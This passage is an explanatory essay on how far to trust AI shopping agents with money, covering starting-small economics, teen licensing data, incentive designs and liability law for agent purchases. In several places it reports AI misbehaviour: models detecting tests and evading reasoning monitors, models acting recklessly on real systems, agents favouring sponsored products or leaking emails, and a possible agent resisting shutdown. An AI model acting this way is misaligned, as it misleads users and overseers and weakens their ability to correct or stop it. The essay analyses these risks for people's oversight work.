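With d at 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so the threshold is 19 × $20 = $380. This buyer can be trusted with $50 but would disappear with $5,000. A more patient buyer, with d at 0.99, has a threshold of $1,980, still well below $5,000. To trust the first buyer with $5,000, the client would have to make the job worth about $263 a period.

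Suppose one buyer in five would steal only when the stakes are large, and the others would never steal. All of them behave identically under a $50 limit, so after 300 clean purchases the client should still put the chance of having hired a thief at one in five. The expected loss on the first $5,000 purchase is therefore $1,000. The 3/n bound would put it at no more than about $50, because it assumes the same failure rate at all stakes.

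*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In its models, only actions can demonstrate reliability, so even someone who means to "cash in" later benefits from being reliable for a while. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the usual pattern in this literature is that someone builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy has secret information but at first does not use it, so the target concludes that the spy knows nothing and begins to act more openly.

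Sobel's theory is also reassuring because it explains how long-term arrangements can work without a binding contract. The thief serves the client honestly as long as the limit stays below $380, so if she never needs to spend more than that, she doesn't need to find out which kind of buyer she has.

### How quickly to raise the stakes

A client who does need to spend $5,000 could first try a limit of $400, which is just enough to tempt a thief. If one buyer in five is a thief, the trial costs her $80 on average, compared with $1,000 if she starts at $5,000. But the trial works only if the buyer doesn't know what comes next. A thief who expects a $5,000 limit in the following period will wait, because stealing $400 now would mean giving up 0.95 × $5,000 = $4,750. A published schedule of promotions can therefore postpone the theft until the buyer reaches the highest limit.

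Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled partnerships in which neither side knows the other's intentions. The partners choose the stakes together, and either can betray the other at any time. In the outcome he studied, they start with small stakes. His later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that in the most efficient arrangements the stakes grow over time and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first.

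This result is more encouraging than the $400 trial, probably in part because a partner who waits to cheat risks being cheated first. A thief who works for an honest client can wait without that risk. Someone delegating to an AI agent is closer to the client's position than to that of Watson's partners, so a dishonest agent is less certain to reveal itself quickly.

In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) tested the idea with students who played a two-stage game for real money. The stakes totalled ten tokens across the two stages. In each stage, a player could keep that stage's tokens or give the partner three times as many. Both players earn more if both give than if both keep, but each is tempted to keep.

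The division of the stakes determines how much the first stage reveals. If each stage has five tokens at stake, giving in the first costs a player five tokens, and persuading the partner to give in the second is worth up to 15. If the first stage has one token and the second has nine, giving in the first costs one token and can bring in 27. Almost any selfish player would pay one token for that chance, so generosity in the first stage is weak evidence that a player is unselfish.

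Total earnings were highest when roughly a third of the stakes came first and two thirds later. Players who chose the division themselves moved towards this split over time. The share of them who put more at stake in the second stage than in the first rose from 36% in the first six rounds to 54% in the last six. Over the last ten rounds, pairs who chose their own stakes earned about 10% more than pairs whose stakes a computer chose at random.

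A parent who loads $100 onto a teenager's card and later loads $200 happens to follow the best split, with a third of the total at stake in the first step. A user who raises an AI agent's limit from $50 to $5,000 puts only 1% of the total at stake in the first step. The ratio comes from one game with two stages and anonymous partners, so using it as a rule for spending limits would be rash. But the principle behind it, that good behaviour is poor evidence of good intentions when it requires no sacrifice, applies more widely.

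Sometimes the doubt is about ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) considers companies looking for suppliers in developing countries. A buyer can place a trial order to learn whether the supplier could carry out a large project. To test ability, the trial has to involve similar work, but it doesn't have to tempt the supplier to cheat. A factory that makes 100 good shirts has shown that it can sew, but not that it can find the cloth and workers for 100,000.

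### When a longer record brings less freedom

Two models of long relationships suggest the opposite. *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018) studies a principal who relies on an agent to assess a stream of projects. The agent has lower standards than the principal and would like to fund them all. The principal rewards restraint today by letting the agent fund some bad projects later, but cannot promise to do so forever. Under the best arrangements available to them, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time, and the organisation ends up funding less but earning a better return on what it funds.

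Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014), in *The Burden of Past Promises*, reach a similar result for an owner and an employee. The employee is supposed to choose the project the owner prefers whenever it is available, but the owner cannot see whether it is. Over time the firm goes from flexible to rigid, and its profits fall.

In both models, the principal already knows what the agent wants, so a longer record can't improve her opinion of it, and freedom serves as a reward. Graduated trust makes sense when the principal can still learn something from the record. If a user already knows that her agent overspends by $200 on flights, six more months of the same overspending give her no reason to raise its cap.

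### What happened to teenage drivers

Andreoni and colleagues give the limits a professor sets on her daughter's use of the car as one everyday example of starting small. American states have set similar limits by law since 1996. Under graduated driver licensing, a teenager first drives with a supervisor, then alone with restrictions on night driving, young passengers or both, and later gets a full license. It is the best-studied example of giving teenagers authority in stages.

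Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, found in searches that ended in 2009. Crashes fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% for all crashes and 21% for crashes with injuries, each based on five studies. The reviewers could not determine which parts of the programs reduced crashes most. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, also found the research unclear on this point.

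Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall then studied what happened as the same teenagers grew older. Their paper in the medical journal JAMA used data on fatal crashes in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1986 to 2007. The table compares strong programs, which restrict both night driving and passengers, with no program. The figures come from the paper's abstract, which the State of Connecticut (2011) reprinted on its website.

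| Age | Fatal crashes under a strong program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

The licensing programs clearly helped 16-year-olds, but the data for all four ages combined are consistent with no effect. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes the researchers' estimate that, for strong and weak programs combined, there were 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, points out that the restrictions no longer apply at 18.

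### Restriction and learning

The increase at 18 has at least two possible explanations. The first is that restricted teenagers learn less. *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) reports the researchers' suggestion that supervised driving is really co-driving, and that some lessons come only from driving alone. The second is that some teenagers avoid the program. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* describes the suggestion that they wait until their 18th birthday, when most states drop the requirements. If so, more 18-year-olds would be complete beginners.

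Later evidence fits the second explanation well. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed more than 120,000 new drivers in Ohio for a year. Applicants under 18 had to hold a learner's permit for at least six months, take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional driving lessons, and practise for 50 hours. Those 18 or over could skip all of this.

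| Age when licensed | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|
| 16 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 179.9 |
| 19 to 20 | 156.2 |
| 21 to 24 | 130.5 |

People who get a license at 18 may differ from those who get one at 16, for example in family income. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighborhood income and education, time with a permit and test results, the crash rate of drivers licensed at 16 was still 19% lower than that of drivers licensed at 18. Some of the remaining gap may be due to training and to restrictions that kept the younger drivers off the road at night.

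New Jersey allows a cleaner comparison because it is the only state whose graduated rules also cover older beginners, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014). The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that teenagers who got a license as soon as they turned 17 and had driven for a year crashed 25% to 36% less often than 18-year-olds who had just started. Experience seems to matter a good deal, even among drivers of the same age.

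The timing of new drivers' crashes is the most useful result for deciding when to trust an agent. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, a plan for a randomized trial, notes that crash risk typically peaks in the first two to three months after a driver gets a license and falls to adult levels after 18 to 24 months. Curry, Foss and Williams also describe crash rates that start high and drop quickly over the first year for drivers licensed between 18 and 20. Months of supervised driving without an accident evidently do not guarantee safe driving alone, because much of that record is due to the parent in the passenger seat.

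By analogy, a user should watch an agent most closely just after giving it more authority, when she may be most inclined to relax. But the licensing studies test only part of the idea of graduated trust. The restrictions end at 18 in nearly every state, whatever the driver's record, so the studies can compare licensing with and without stages but can't tell us whether promotion on merit works better than promotion by date.

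### What an agent has to lose

A teenager who misuses a debit card may lose it and face an unpleasant conversation. An AI agent that misuses its authority loses nothing it is known to care about. It also gains nothing by stealing, so $5,000 may be no more tempting to it than $50. The $380 threshold therefore doesn't apply directly to the agent, and the agent's record is mainly evidence of ability, as with the trial order for shirts.

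A good record on small purchases still has gaps. Buying a $50 kettle requires few of the skills needed to book a $5,000 holiday, which involves dates, baggage rules and refund terms. Spending the same $5,000 on 100 kettles would be a smaller step, unless a supplier failed to deliver.

Raising an agent's spending limit gives other people more reason to deceive it. Suppose a fraudster can build a fake shop aimed at one user's agent for $100, and the trick works one time in ten. With a $50 limit, the fraudster can expect to take in only $5, so the shop isn't worth building. With a $5,000 limit, the expected take is $500. The agent may behave exactly as before, but it earned its clean record when nobody had a good reason to deceive it.

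The provider also has money at stake, so the threshold applies to it. If it earns $20 a month from a subscriber and d is 0.95 per month, keeping her is worth $380. Steering her to a worse $5,000 holiday for a hidden 4% commission would gain it $200, which is less than it would lose if she were sure to notice and leave. If she has only a one in ten chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to $38, and the commission on any purchase above $950 exceeds it. She could not learn this from the provider's good behaviour on kettles. A large provider has a stronger reason to be careful than the calculation suggests, because it could lose many subscribers at once in a scandal.

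### What an agent keeps from one task to the next

Teenagers who overdraw an account usually remember it, but a language model does not normally change after each task. An agent built on one can save a note about its mistake, which helps only if the software keeps the note and shows it to the model at the right moment. Su makes the same point about incentives written as text, which are lost when the agent's working context is reset unless the software stores them and the agent reads them again.

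A small spending limit contains the damage while a teenager learns, and it gives the parent evidence. For an agent that does not learn from its work, a small limit provides only the evidence. A user who supervises such an agent for another six months shouldn't expect it to improve.

Restricting an agent that isn't learning from its work doesn't slow its progress, whereas restricting teenage drivers may deprive them of practice. The agent's past record also stays relevant for longer, because an agent with the same model, tools and notes is roughly the same in March as it was in January, while a 16-year-old driver may have changed.

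### New versions and identical copies

Few agents run on the same model for long. On Chain of Thought, Cisco's Jeetu Patel estimated that a new model now comes out every three to four months, compared with every 12 to 18 months in the past. An agent that makes five purchases a week completes 65 to 87 purchases in three to four months. If the provider then replaces the model, that record belongs to the old model, even though the agent's name hasn't changed. If the user raised the agent's spending limit because of that record, the higher limit now applies to the new model.

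The new model is often more capable, so the change may well be an improvement. But better average performance doesn't rule out a new weakness in some task the old model handled well. Su proposes a way to measure how much an agent's conduct has changed. The owner runs a fixed set of test tasks before and after an update and compares how often the agent chooses each action. If the old version asked for approval in 60% of cases and bought without asking in 40%, and the new one does so in 45% and 55%, the distance between them is 0.15 and the stability score is

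1 − 0.15 = 0.85

A score near 1 would justify carrying over most of the old record. But the score is an average, so a new version that behaves the same in 99 tasks and sends the user's savings to a stranger in the hundredth would still score very well.

The number of copies matters too. Suppose 1,000 users each have a separate assistant with a 1% chance of falling for a fake shop in a given month. If the assistants fail independently, about ten users lose money every month. If they are copies of one model that share a weakness, then in the extreme case a scam fools all of them in one month out of 100 on average, and nobody loses money in the other 99.

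The average loss is the same in both cases, but a clean record provides very different evidence. A month without losses would be remarkable among 1,000 independent assistants but is normal among identical copies, so the copies' thousand clean records are worth little more than one. A parent, by contrast, can assume that the neighbors' children won't all make the same mistake at the same time.

Having many copies of an agent can also help. When one user discovers a fault, the provider can correct it for everyone, and a new user can benefit from the record of purchases that other people's agents have already made. A parent has no comparable record of how a teenager behaved in other families.

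### When an agent recognises a test

Teenagers drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. A model can pick up signs that a task is a test, such as an invented company or a temptation placed too conveniently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves better because of it, but it makes a good result harder to interpret, since nobody can be sure that the model would act the same way with a real customer.

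Mistaking a real situation for a simulated one can be worse than the reverse. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about cases in which its models had affected real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake made that untrue. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

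Neither finding comes from shopping, but both matter to anyone who wants to give an agent more authority after a trial. A trial provides useful evidence if the agent treats it as real. If the agent behaves well only because it has recognised the trial, the user learns too little. Such an agent may also spend carelessly if it later mistakes a real purchase for a trial. Trials are more convincing when they use ordinary tasks, with the same shops, messages and interruptions as the real work.

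An agent that can tell tests from real work could also follow the pattern in Sobel's models without a long period of honest service, because it would have to behave well only when someone was checking. The evidence on test recognition doesn't show that any commercial agent plans to do this.

### Rehearsing the large purchase

A developer can test how an agent would handle $5,000 by giving it an imaginary $5,000 to spend thousands of times, paying only to run the agent, while a parent has to infer how a teenager would handle that much from smaller sums or hand over the money. Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 trials with invented shoppers and found patterns that no single customer could have detected.

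A rehearsal can test a proposed action as well as the agent. On Chain of Thought, Patel describes how Cisco's software tests a repair that an agent recommends for a computer network. The software builds a digital twin, a working copy of the network, and runs recorded traffic through it with the repair in place. The repair reaches the real network only if the copy keeps working. A much simpler rehearsal for a holiday booking would fill the basket, calculate the total and check the dates against the family's calendar before paying.

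Patel also warns that a model that does well in one test may not do well in a customer's own setting, and he recommends that companies build their own tests. The advice is sound, even though Cisco bought a company in this field in 2026 and so has something to sell. A company could replay last year's purchase requests through a new version of its agent and compare its choices with those made last year before letting it spend anything.

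If the new version does worse, the company may be able to go back to the old one, which parents can't do with a teenager. Patel expects older models to remain in use for some time because they are cheaper. But going back doesn't recover lost money, and it isn't possible for a user whose provider has withdrawn the old model.

People can also inspect software, for instance by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. This may reveal that an agent chose a suitable hotel for a bad reason. But OpenAI's system card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Written reasoning is useful evidence of how an agent reached a decision, but it can't fully replace checking what the agent did.

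A few thousand realistic simulated purchases at $5,000 are probably better evidence of how often an agent will make ordinary mistakes at that level than 300 real purchases at $50. The simulations are less convincing when a fraudster might try something the tests don't include, or when the agent can tell that the money isn't real. A user could partly address this by allowing only refundable purchases at first under the higher limit.

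### Continued use as an incentive

Teenagers with a debit card behave well partly because they want to keep it. Su asks whether an AI agent that persists for months, with its own memory and account, could have a similar reason to behave well. He proposes making the agent's later budget and permissions depend on its verified results, so that it acts as if the future mattered. He does not assume that the agent has feelings about its future.

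His condition for sustained effort has the same form as the one for the dishonest buyer. Suppose an agent earns 1.5 credits a period by working carefully and 2 by cutting corners, where a credit pays for computing. Cutting corners gains 0.5 now and costs 1.5 in every later period. Careful work pays if

0.5 ≤ 1.5·d/(1 − d)

This holds when d is at least 0.25. For an employee, d depends on patience and job security. In Su's design, it depends on whether the software preserves the agent's memory, account and record of service. Wiping them reduces d to zero. The formula is optimistic because it assumes careful work always preserves the relationship, although in Su's model a careful agent can still fail through bad luck.

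Su tested the design in a simulation with 20 runs of 3,000 tasks each. The full system produced $16.67 of value for each dollar of resources, in the simulation's own units, compared with $7.09 for an agent with fixed instructions. He then removed one part at a time. The return fell by 79% without the program that matched models and resources to tasks, and by 48% without the graded levels of authority. Removing the value of continued service changed the return by 0.1%.

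According to Su, the simulated bonuses were already large enough to make effort worthwhile, so the prospect of future work added no further incentive. The agent in the full system kept working hard throughout, while effort under the other arrangements fell almost to nothing. But only the agent in the full system had a built-in preference for effort, so its persistence is weak evidence that a long relationship sustains effort.

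A second experiment used two real models and 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a meeting time that suited several calendars. Half the prompts were neutral, and the rest told the model that its "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. With a small model and one attempt at each task, 54 of the 60 answers were correct after the neutral prompt and 52 after the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, let it reason at greater length and allowed a second attempt after a failure, all 60 answers were correct with either prompt, but the cost was 4.8 times as high.

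The models in this test could not earn a bonus or lose a job, so the experiment measured the effect of words. It was also small, and most of the tasks were so easy that they left little room for improvement. The result seems to conflict with Malenfant's game, in which stated payoffs changed what some models did. This may be because Malenfant's models chose between two actions with different rewards, while Su's had to find a single right answer and were presumably already trying to do so.

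Su also warns that if the incentive worked, an agent that valued its continued operation would lose something whenever its user switched it off, and a capable one might learn to prevent that. The user would have made the agent's good record more meaningful but the agent harder to cancel. Su proposes keeping the agent's early authority low and letting the owner reset it easily, without its agreement. But an agent that expects a reset at any moment has little future to protect, which weakens the incentive the design was meant to create.

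## Who bears the loss when an authorised agent gets it wrong

Even a user who sets sensible limits and tests her agent will sometimes receive something she did not want, and someone has to pay for it. According to Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, no law in force in the United States, the EU or Britain in November 2026 dealt specifically with purchases by AI agents. Courts and banks have to use older rules about people who act for others.

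### What an agent has authority to do

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated to it. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes the agent may act because of something the principal said or did.

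Suppose the owner of a rental flat tells a plumber that her manager handles repairs, but privately forbids the manager to spend more than $500. The manager orders $2,000 of work. He has no actual authority to do this, but the plumber has good reason to think he does, so the owner owes the plumber $2,000. She can then claim against the manager for breaking his duty to follow her instructions, but she can recover only what he is able to pay.

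If she dismisses the manager, his actual authority ends as soon as he has notice of it. His apparent authority lasts until the plumber no longer has reason to believe he acts for her, so she should tell the plumber too. A user who disconnects an AI agent may have the same problem with a shop that hasn't heard about it.

### Whether a teenager can bind a parent

Under the Restatement, almost anyone can act as an agent, including a minor, but the principal needs the legal capacity to make the deal. USLegal's *Appointing an Agent* adds that people who knowingly appoint an agent cannot later escape the deal by pointing to the agent's incapacity. If a parent sends a 15-year-old to buy groceries with the parent's card, the parent must pay, even if the teenager chose badly.

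A teenager who spends her allowance on sneakers is buying for herself, not as her parent's agent, and as a minor she can usually get out of the contract, as LibreTexts' *Capacity* explains. The debit-card comparison blurs this case with that of a teenager sent out to buy her parent's groceries. An AI agent that buys headphones for its user resembles the second teenager, and the user probably can't cancel the purchase on the grounds that the software has poor judgement.

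The comparison with a teenager also fails when the user tries to recover her loss. A parent may have a weak legal claim against a 15-year-old, but a user has none against software, which owns nothing. Strictly, an AI agent is not an agent in law, because agency requires two persons who both consent. A court could treat the software as the user's tool and the purchase as her own, or it could apply agency law by analogy. The shop would probably get its money either way.

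Businesses that use AI face the same risk. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service software promised a passenger a price the airline did not want to offer. The airline was liable for the promise.

### Theft, disobedience and bad choices

Even if the shop has a right to payment, the user's bank may have to refund her. For debit cards, this depends on Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts. It covers prepaid cards, including the kind a parent might give a teenager, but not business accounts.

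The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers best against theft. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft can lose at most $50. If she reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first theft, she can lose at most $500. After that, she may have to bear all further losses that an earlier report would have prevented. The bank can't charge her more for being careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

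The rule is much harsher when the cardholder gave someone the card. The official commentary in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), uses the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the cardholder allowed. The cardholder is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make payments.

Suppose a user gives an agent her debit card details to buy up to $100 of groceries, and it buys a $900 television. On Tuesday she tells the bank to stop accepting payments from the agent, but on Wednesday the agent spends another $300. If the rule for family members applies, she bears the $900 but not the $300. Telling the agent to stop, or disconnecting it in the provider's app, would not have protected her in the same way, because she has to notify the bank.

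A careful user whose agent ignores a clear instruction may therefore lose everything the agent spends, even though a user who wrote her PIN on a card that was later stolen can limit her loss to $50 by reporting the theft promptly.

The user has an even weaker case when the agent makes a bad choice within its instructions. In Wagman's example of the family holiday, the agent had permission for every payment, so the bank has no unauthorised payment to refund. The family would have to persuade the airline and the hotel to take back bookings that match what the agent ordered.

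### Whether the debit-card rule reaches software

Under Regulation E, a user who gives an AI agent access to her card probably bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority. A payment counts as unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it, and not if she gave that person her card and they exceeded their authority. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. If the agent is merely her tool, she started the payment herself. If the agent's provider started it, the provider is an organisation to which she gave access.

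A user has a better argument that a payment was unauthorised if a criminal was involved. Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card details from the consumer through fraud. If a fake shop tricks an agent into revealing the user's card number and a criminal uses it the next day, the case looks like ordinary theft. If the fake shop instead persuades the agent to pay for goods that never arrive, the agent made the payment, and the bank could argue that the user had authorised the agent to pay.

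Regulators have not settled who bears these losses, according to Chargeflow. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that the usual limit on consumers' losses may not apply when an agent pays. The association represents banks, which would have to cover more of these losses if the limit applied. But the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) also concludes that a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even when the agent did something she never intended.

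### Credit cards and European law

Credit cards come under a separate American rule, Regulation Z. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use as $50. Goodwin explains that a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that broke its instructions. However, a cardholder can also dispute a purchase if she does not accept the goods or the shop does not deliver them as agreed, so she might refuse the television when it arrives. That right would not help the family whose airline provided exactly the flights the agent had booked.

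Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, liability depends first on whether the payer consented to the payment. If she did not, the bank must normally refund it. Her share of the loss from a stolen card is at most €50, unless she was dishonest or grossly negligent. It is less clear who bears the loss when an agent ignores its instructions. The bank could argue that she consented when she connected the agent, or that sharing her credentials was grossly negligent.

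European shoppers have better protection against bad choices because they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right applies whether the agent or the user picked the wrong headphones. But it does not cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, which can be among an agent's most expensive purchases.

| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | EU |
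|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | $50 or $500, depending on when she reports it; possibly more after 60 days | Up to $50 | Up to €50, unless she was dishonest or grossly negligent |
| The agent ignored her instructions | Probably everything until she tells the bank | Probably everything, unless she can dispute the goods | Unsettled |
| The agent chose badly within its instructions | Everything, unless the shop takes a return | The same, if the shop delivered as agreed | The same, but she can return most goods within 14 days |

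Card companies can promise more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments. It also warns that an agent looking for lower fees might pay through a newer system that lacks the same protections, such as one based on cryptocurrency. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider to cover incorrect purchases by AI.

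British law can also protect people who authorised a payment. When a fraudster tricks a customer into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving payment firms generally split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to £85,000. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that a similar rule for AI agents could be expensive for payment firms because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

### Three accurate records of one shirt

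A user may need evidence before any of these rules can help her. Suppose she challenges the charge in Luitel's example, where the agent bought a shirt it was only supposed to find. The retailer's records show an order through her account, the agent provider's show her instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she gave the agent.

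Luitel proposes giving the task a reference number that every company would include in its records. The provider would turn the instruction into a signed rule, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", for the user to approve. The retailer would check the rule at checkout and refuse the order. The user would then get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy something without permission.

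Better records alone might not get her money back. Even if she proved that the agent disobeyed her, she would still be liable under the debit-card rule for family members, because she gave the agent access and had not yet warned the bank. The proof would be more useful in a claim against the provider, if the provider's terms allow one.

The records could change the result if the retailer received them before the sale. A retailer that sees a valid login can reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to buy, unless it has also received a signed rule against buying, in which case the agent no longer has apparent authority. AP2's signed mandates could carry such a rule, although Luitel points out that the protocol does not determine who bears the loss.

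NIST, the American standards agency, is working on ways for agents to prove their authority, but its first project covers agents inside organisations. It has postponed work on agents from untrusted outside sources, such as the one that bought the shirt.

### What the AI AGENT Act would change

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) would set rules for consumers' AI agents. It has been before the Senate commerce committee since July 21, 2026, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

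The U.S. Senate's June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act* would give people a right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software with limited, revocable authority to deal with a large online platform for them. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The introduced bill may differ in some details.

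The draft would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing her foreseeable harm or acting against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would also require the agent to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would. The agent could not use her data for advertising or pass her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. Providers could not use their terms of service to escape these duties, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would count each affected user separately when setting a fine.

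An agent that booked a holiday for the wrong weekend would arguably have broken the duty to follow the user's directions. But the draft holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations, so one bad booking might not be enough for the FTC to act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the introduced bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user, or how to divide losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. The draft sets up a working group on the harm that agents' mistakes could cause to businesses and the government, but the group's task does not include consumers' losses.

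### When a platform may refuse a user's agent

Much of the bill deals with access. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from shopping on its site, and the bill would limit a large platform's freedom to block agents in this way. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a person may use her own account through an agent, or in Hart's terms, who holds the residual control right.

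Suppose making an agent work well with one shop would cost its provider $60,000 and bring the provider and its users $100,000. The effect depends on who controls access.

- If the shop can block any agent, it can wait until the provider has spent the money and then demand half of the gain. The provider would be left with $50,000, less than it spent. It expects this and never builds the connection, so everyone misses a net gain of $40,000.
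- If the shop can never refuse, the provider goes ahead. But suppose the agent's traffic and security problems cost the shop $50,000. Together they are $10,000 worse off, and the provider has little reason to care.
- If the shop must accept agents that meet a safety standard, the provider might spend another $10,000 to reduce the shop's costs to $5,000. The net gain is then $25,000.

Zhang and Xu favour this third arrangement, which they call certified delegation. Their model also includes the user's and the platform's investments, and their simulations illustrate the argument but don't estimate the size of any real dispute. They accept that platforms should have more control where privacy or security matters most, such as on a social network that holds other people's messages.

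Warner's draft follows a similar plan. A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered with the FTC, if the agent repeatedly helped with fraud or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also set reasonable security standards, but would have to report each refusal under them to the FTC. Its main weakness is that the FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, with an evaluation up to 180 days later. The draft would also require people who run their own agents to register, which could discourage hobbyists. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observes that the privacy and security protections such access requires do not exist yet.

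### Whether software can owe a duty of loyalty

A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not take a secret payment from the other side. If a personal shopper accepts a 4% commission from a shoe shop, the client must know and agree. Warner's draft is stricter in one respect. Under it, the user could not consent to an arrangement that benefits the agent at her expense.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that software can't meet such duties. They go through four of them:

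- Loyalty requires the agent to serve one principal, but the companies that train, host and adapt an AI agent all influence what it does.
- Disclosure requires the agent to report its reasons, but a model has no reliable access to its own.
- Care means meeting the standard of a competent professional, and no such standard exists for AI agents.
- Obedience means following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones, and AI agents often fail at both.

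In one set of tests, most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In others, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a stranger called the request urgent. These agents were too ready to follow instructions from anyone, so the stranger did not have to bribe them, as someone might bribe an estate agent.

Like Kolt, Cheong and colleagues also argue that penalties are a poor deterrent for software. That is a good reason not to hold the software itself liable, but it doesn't rule out liability for the provider. They reply that it is hard to prove which of the many companies involved caused the harm, so they want the law to spread responsibility across those that build and supply the agent.

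Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They also reject applying agency law directly to software, but they think its duties give engineers a useful list of harms to prevent. A shop can offer an agent a connection that allows searching but not buying, which works better than threatening to punish the agent for disobedience. They accept that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to train models with these duties in mind. They also want agents to explain their actions well enough for users to correct or prevent mistakes.

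The two sides disagree mainly about how much engineering can fix. A search-only connection would have prevented the shirt purchase. It would not have helped the family on holiday, whose agent needed permission to book and used it badly. A hidden preference for sponsored hotels would be even harder to prevent, because the provider that should remove it may earn money from it.

### Making the party that can prevent the loss pay

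Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented a loss most cheaply and making that party pay. Suppose an agent makes a forbidden purchase once in 1,000 searches, and each forbidden purchase costs the user $30. The average loss is three cents per search. The provider could prevent it with an automatic check that costs one cent per search, while the user would have to spend 60 cents' worth of her time watching each search.

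The check costs the provider a cent and prevents three cents of losses, so the provider should install it. If the user bears those losses, though, the provider saves a cent by leaving the check out. The user can't install it herself and may not know that it is missing. If the provider has to refund her, it has a reason to install the check.

Wagman cites the introduction of chip cards as a precedent. The card industry assigned certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the chip, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to switch. A similar rule could make a shop pay when it ignores a signed instruction that would have stopped the sale.

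Other mistakes are not obviously anyone's fault. In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) imagine an American who asks for blue pants and gets underwear, because the agent used the British meaning of the word. They ask whether the shop, the developer or the user should pay, but don't answer. The developer could probably prevent this mistake for everyone with little effort. But if the user had written only "something blue to wear", she could have prevented the mistake more easily than the developer by adding a few words.

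Deciding such cases one by one could cost more than the clothes. A simpler rule would make the provider refund any purchase that broke a clear, recorded instruction and leave the user to bear other losses. If providers refunded every disappointing purchase, users might take less care with their instructions, and some would claim they had never wanted things they later regretted buying. Insurers use deductibles to deal with the same problem, and the $50 that a bank can charge after a theft works similarly.

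Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the technical standards will agree on such a rule, since each would prefer someone else to bear the loss. Kiplinger suggests that in the meantime users give an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If the account can't be overdrawn, the agent can lose no more than the user has put in, like a teenager with $100 on a card.
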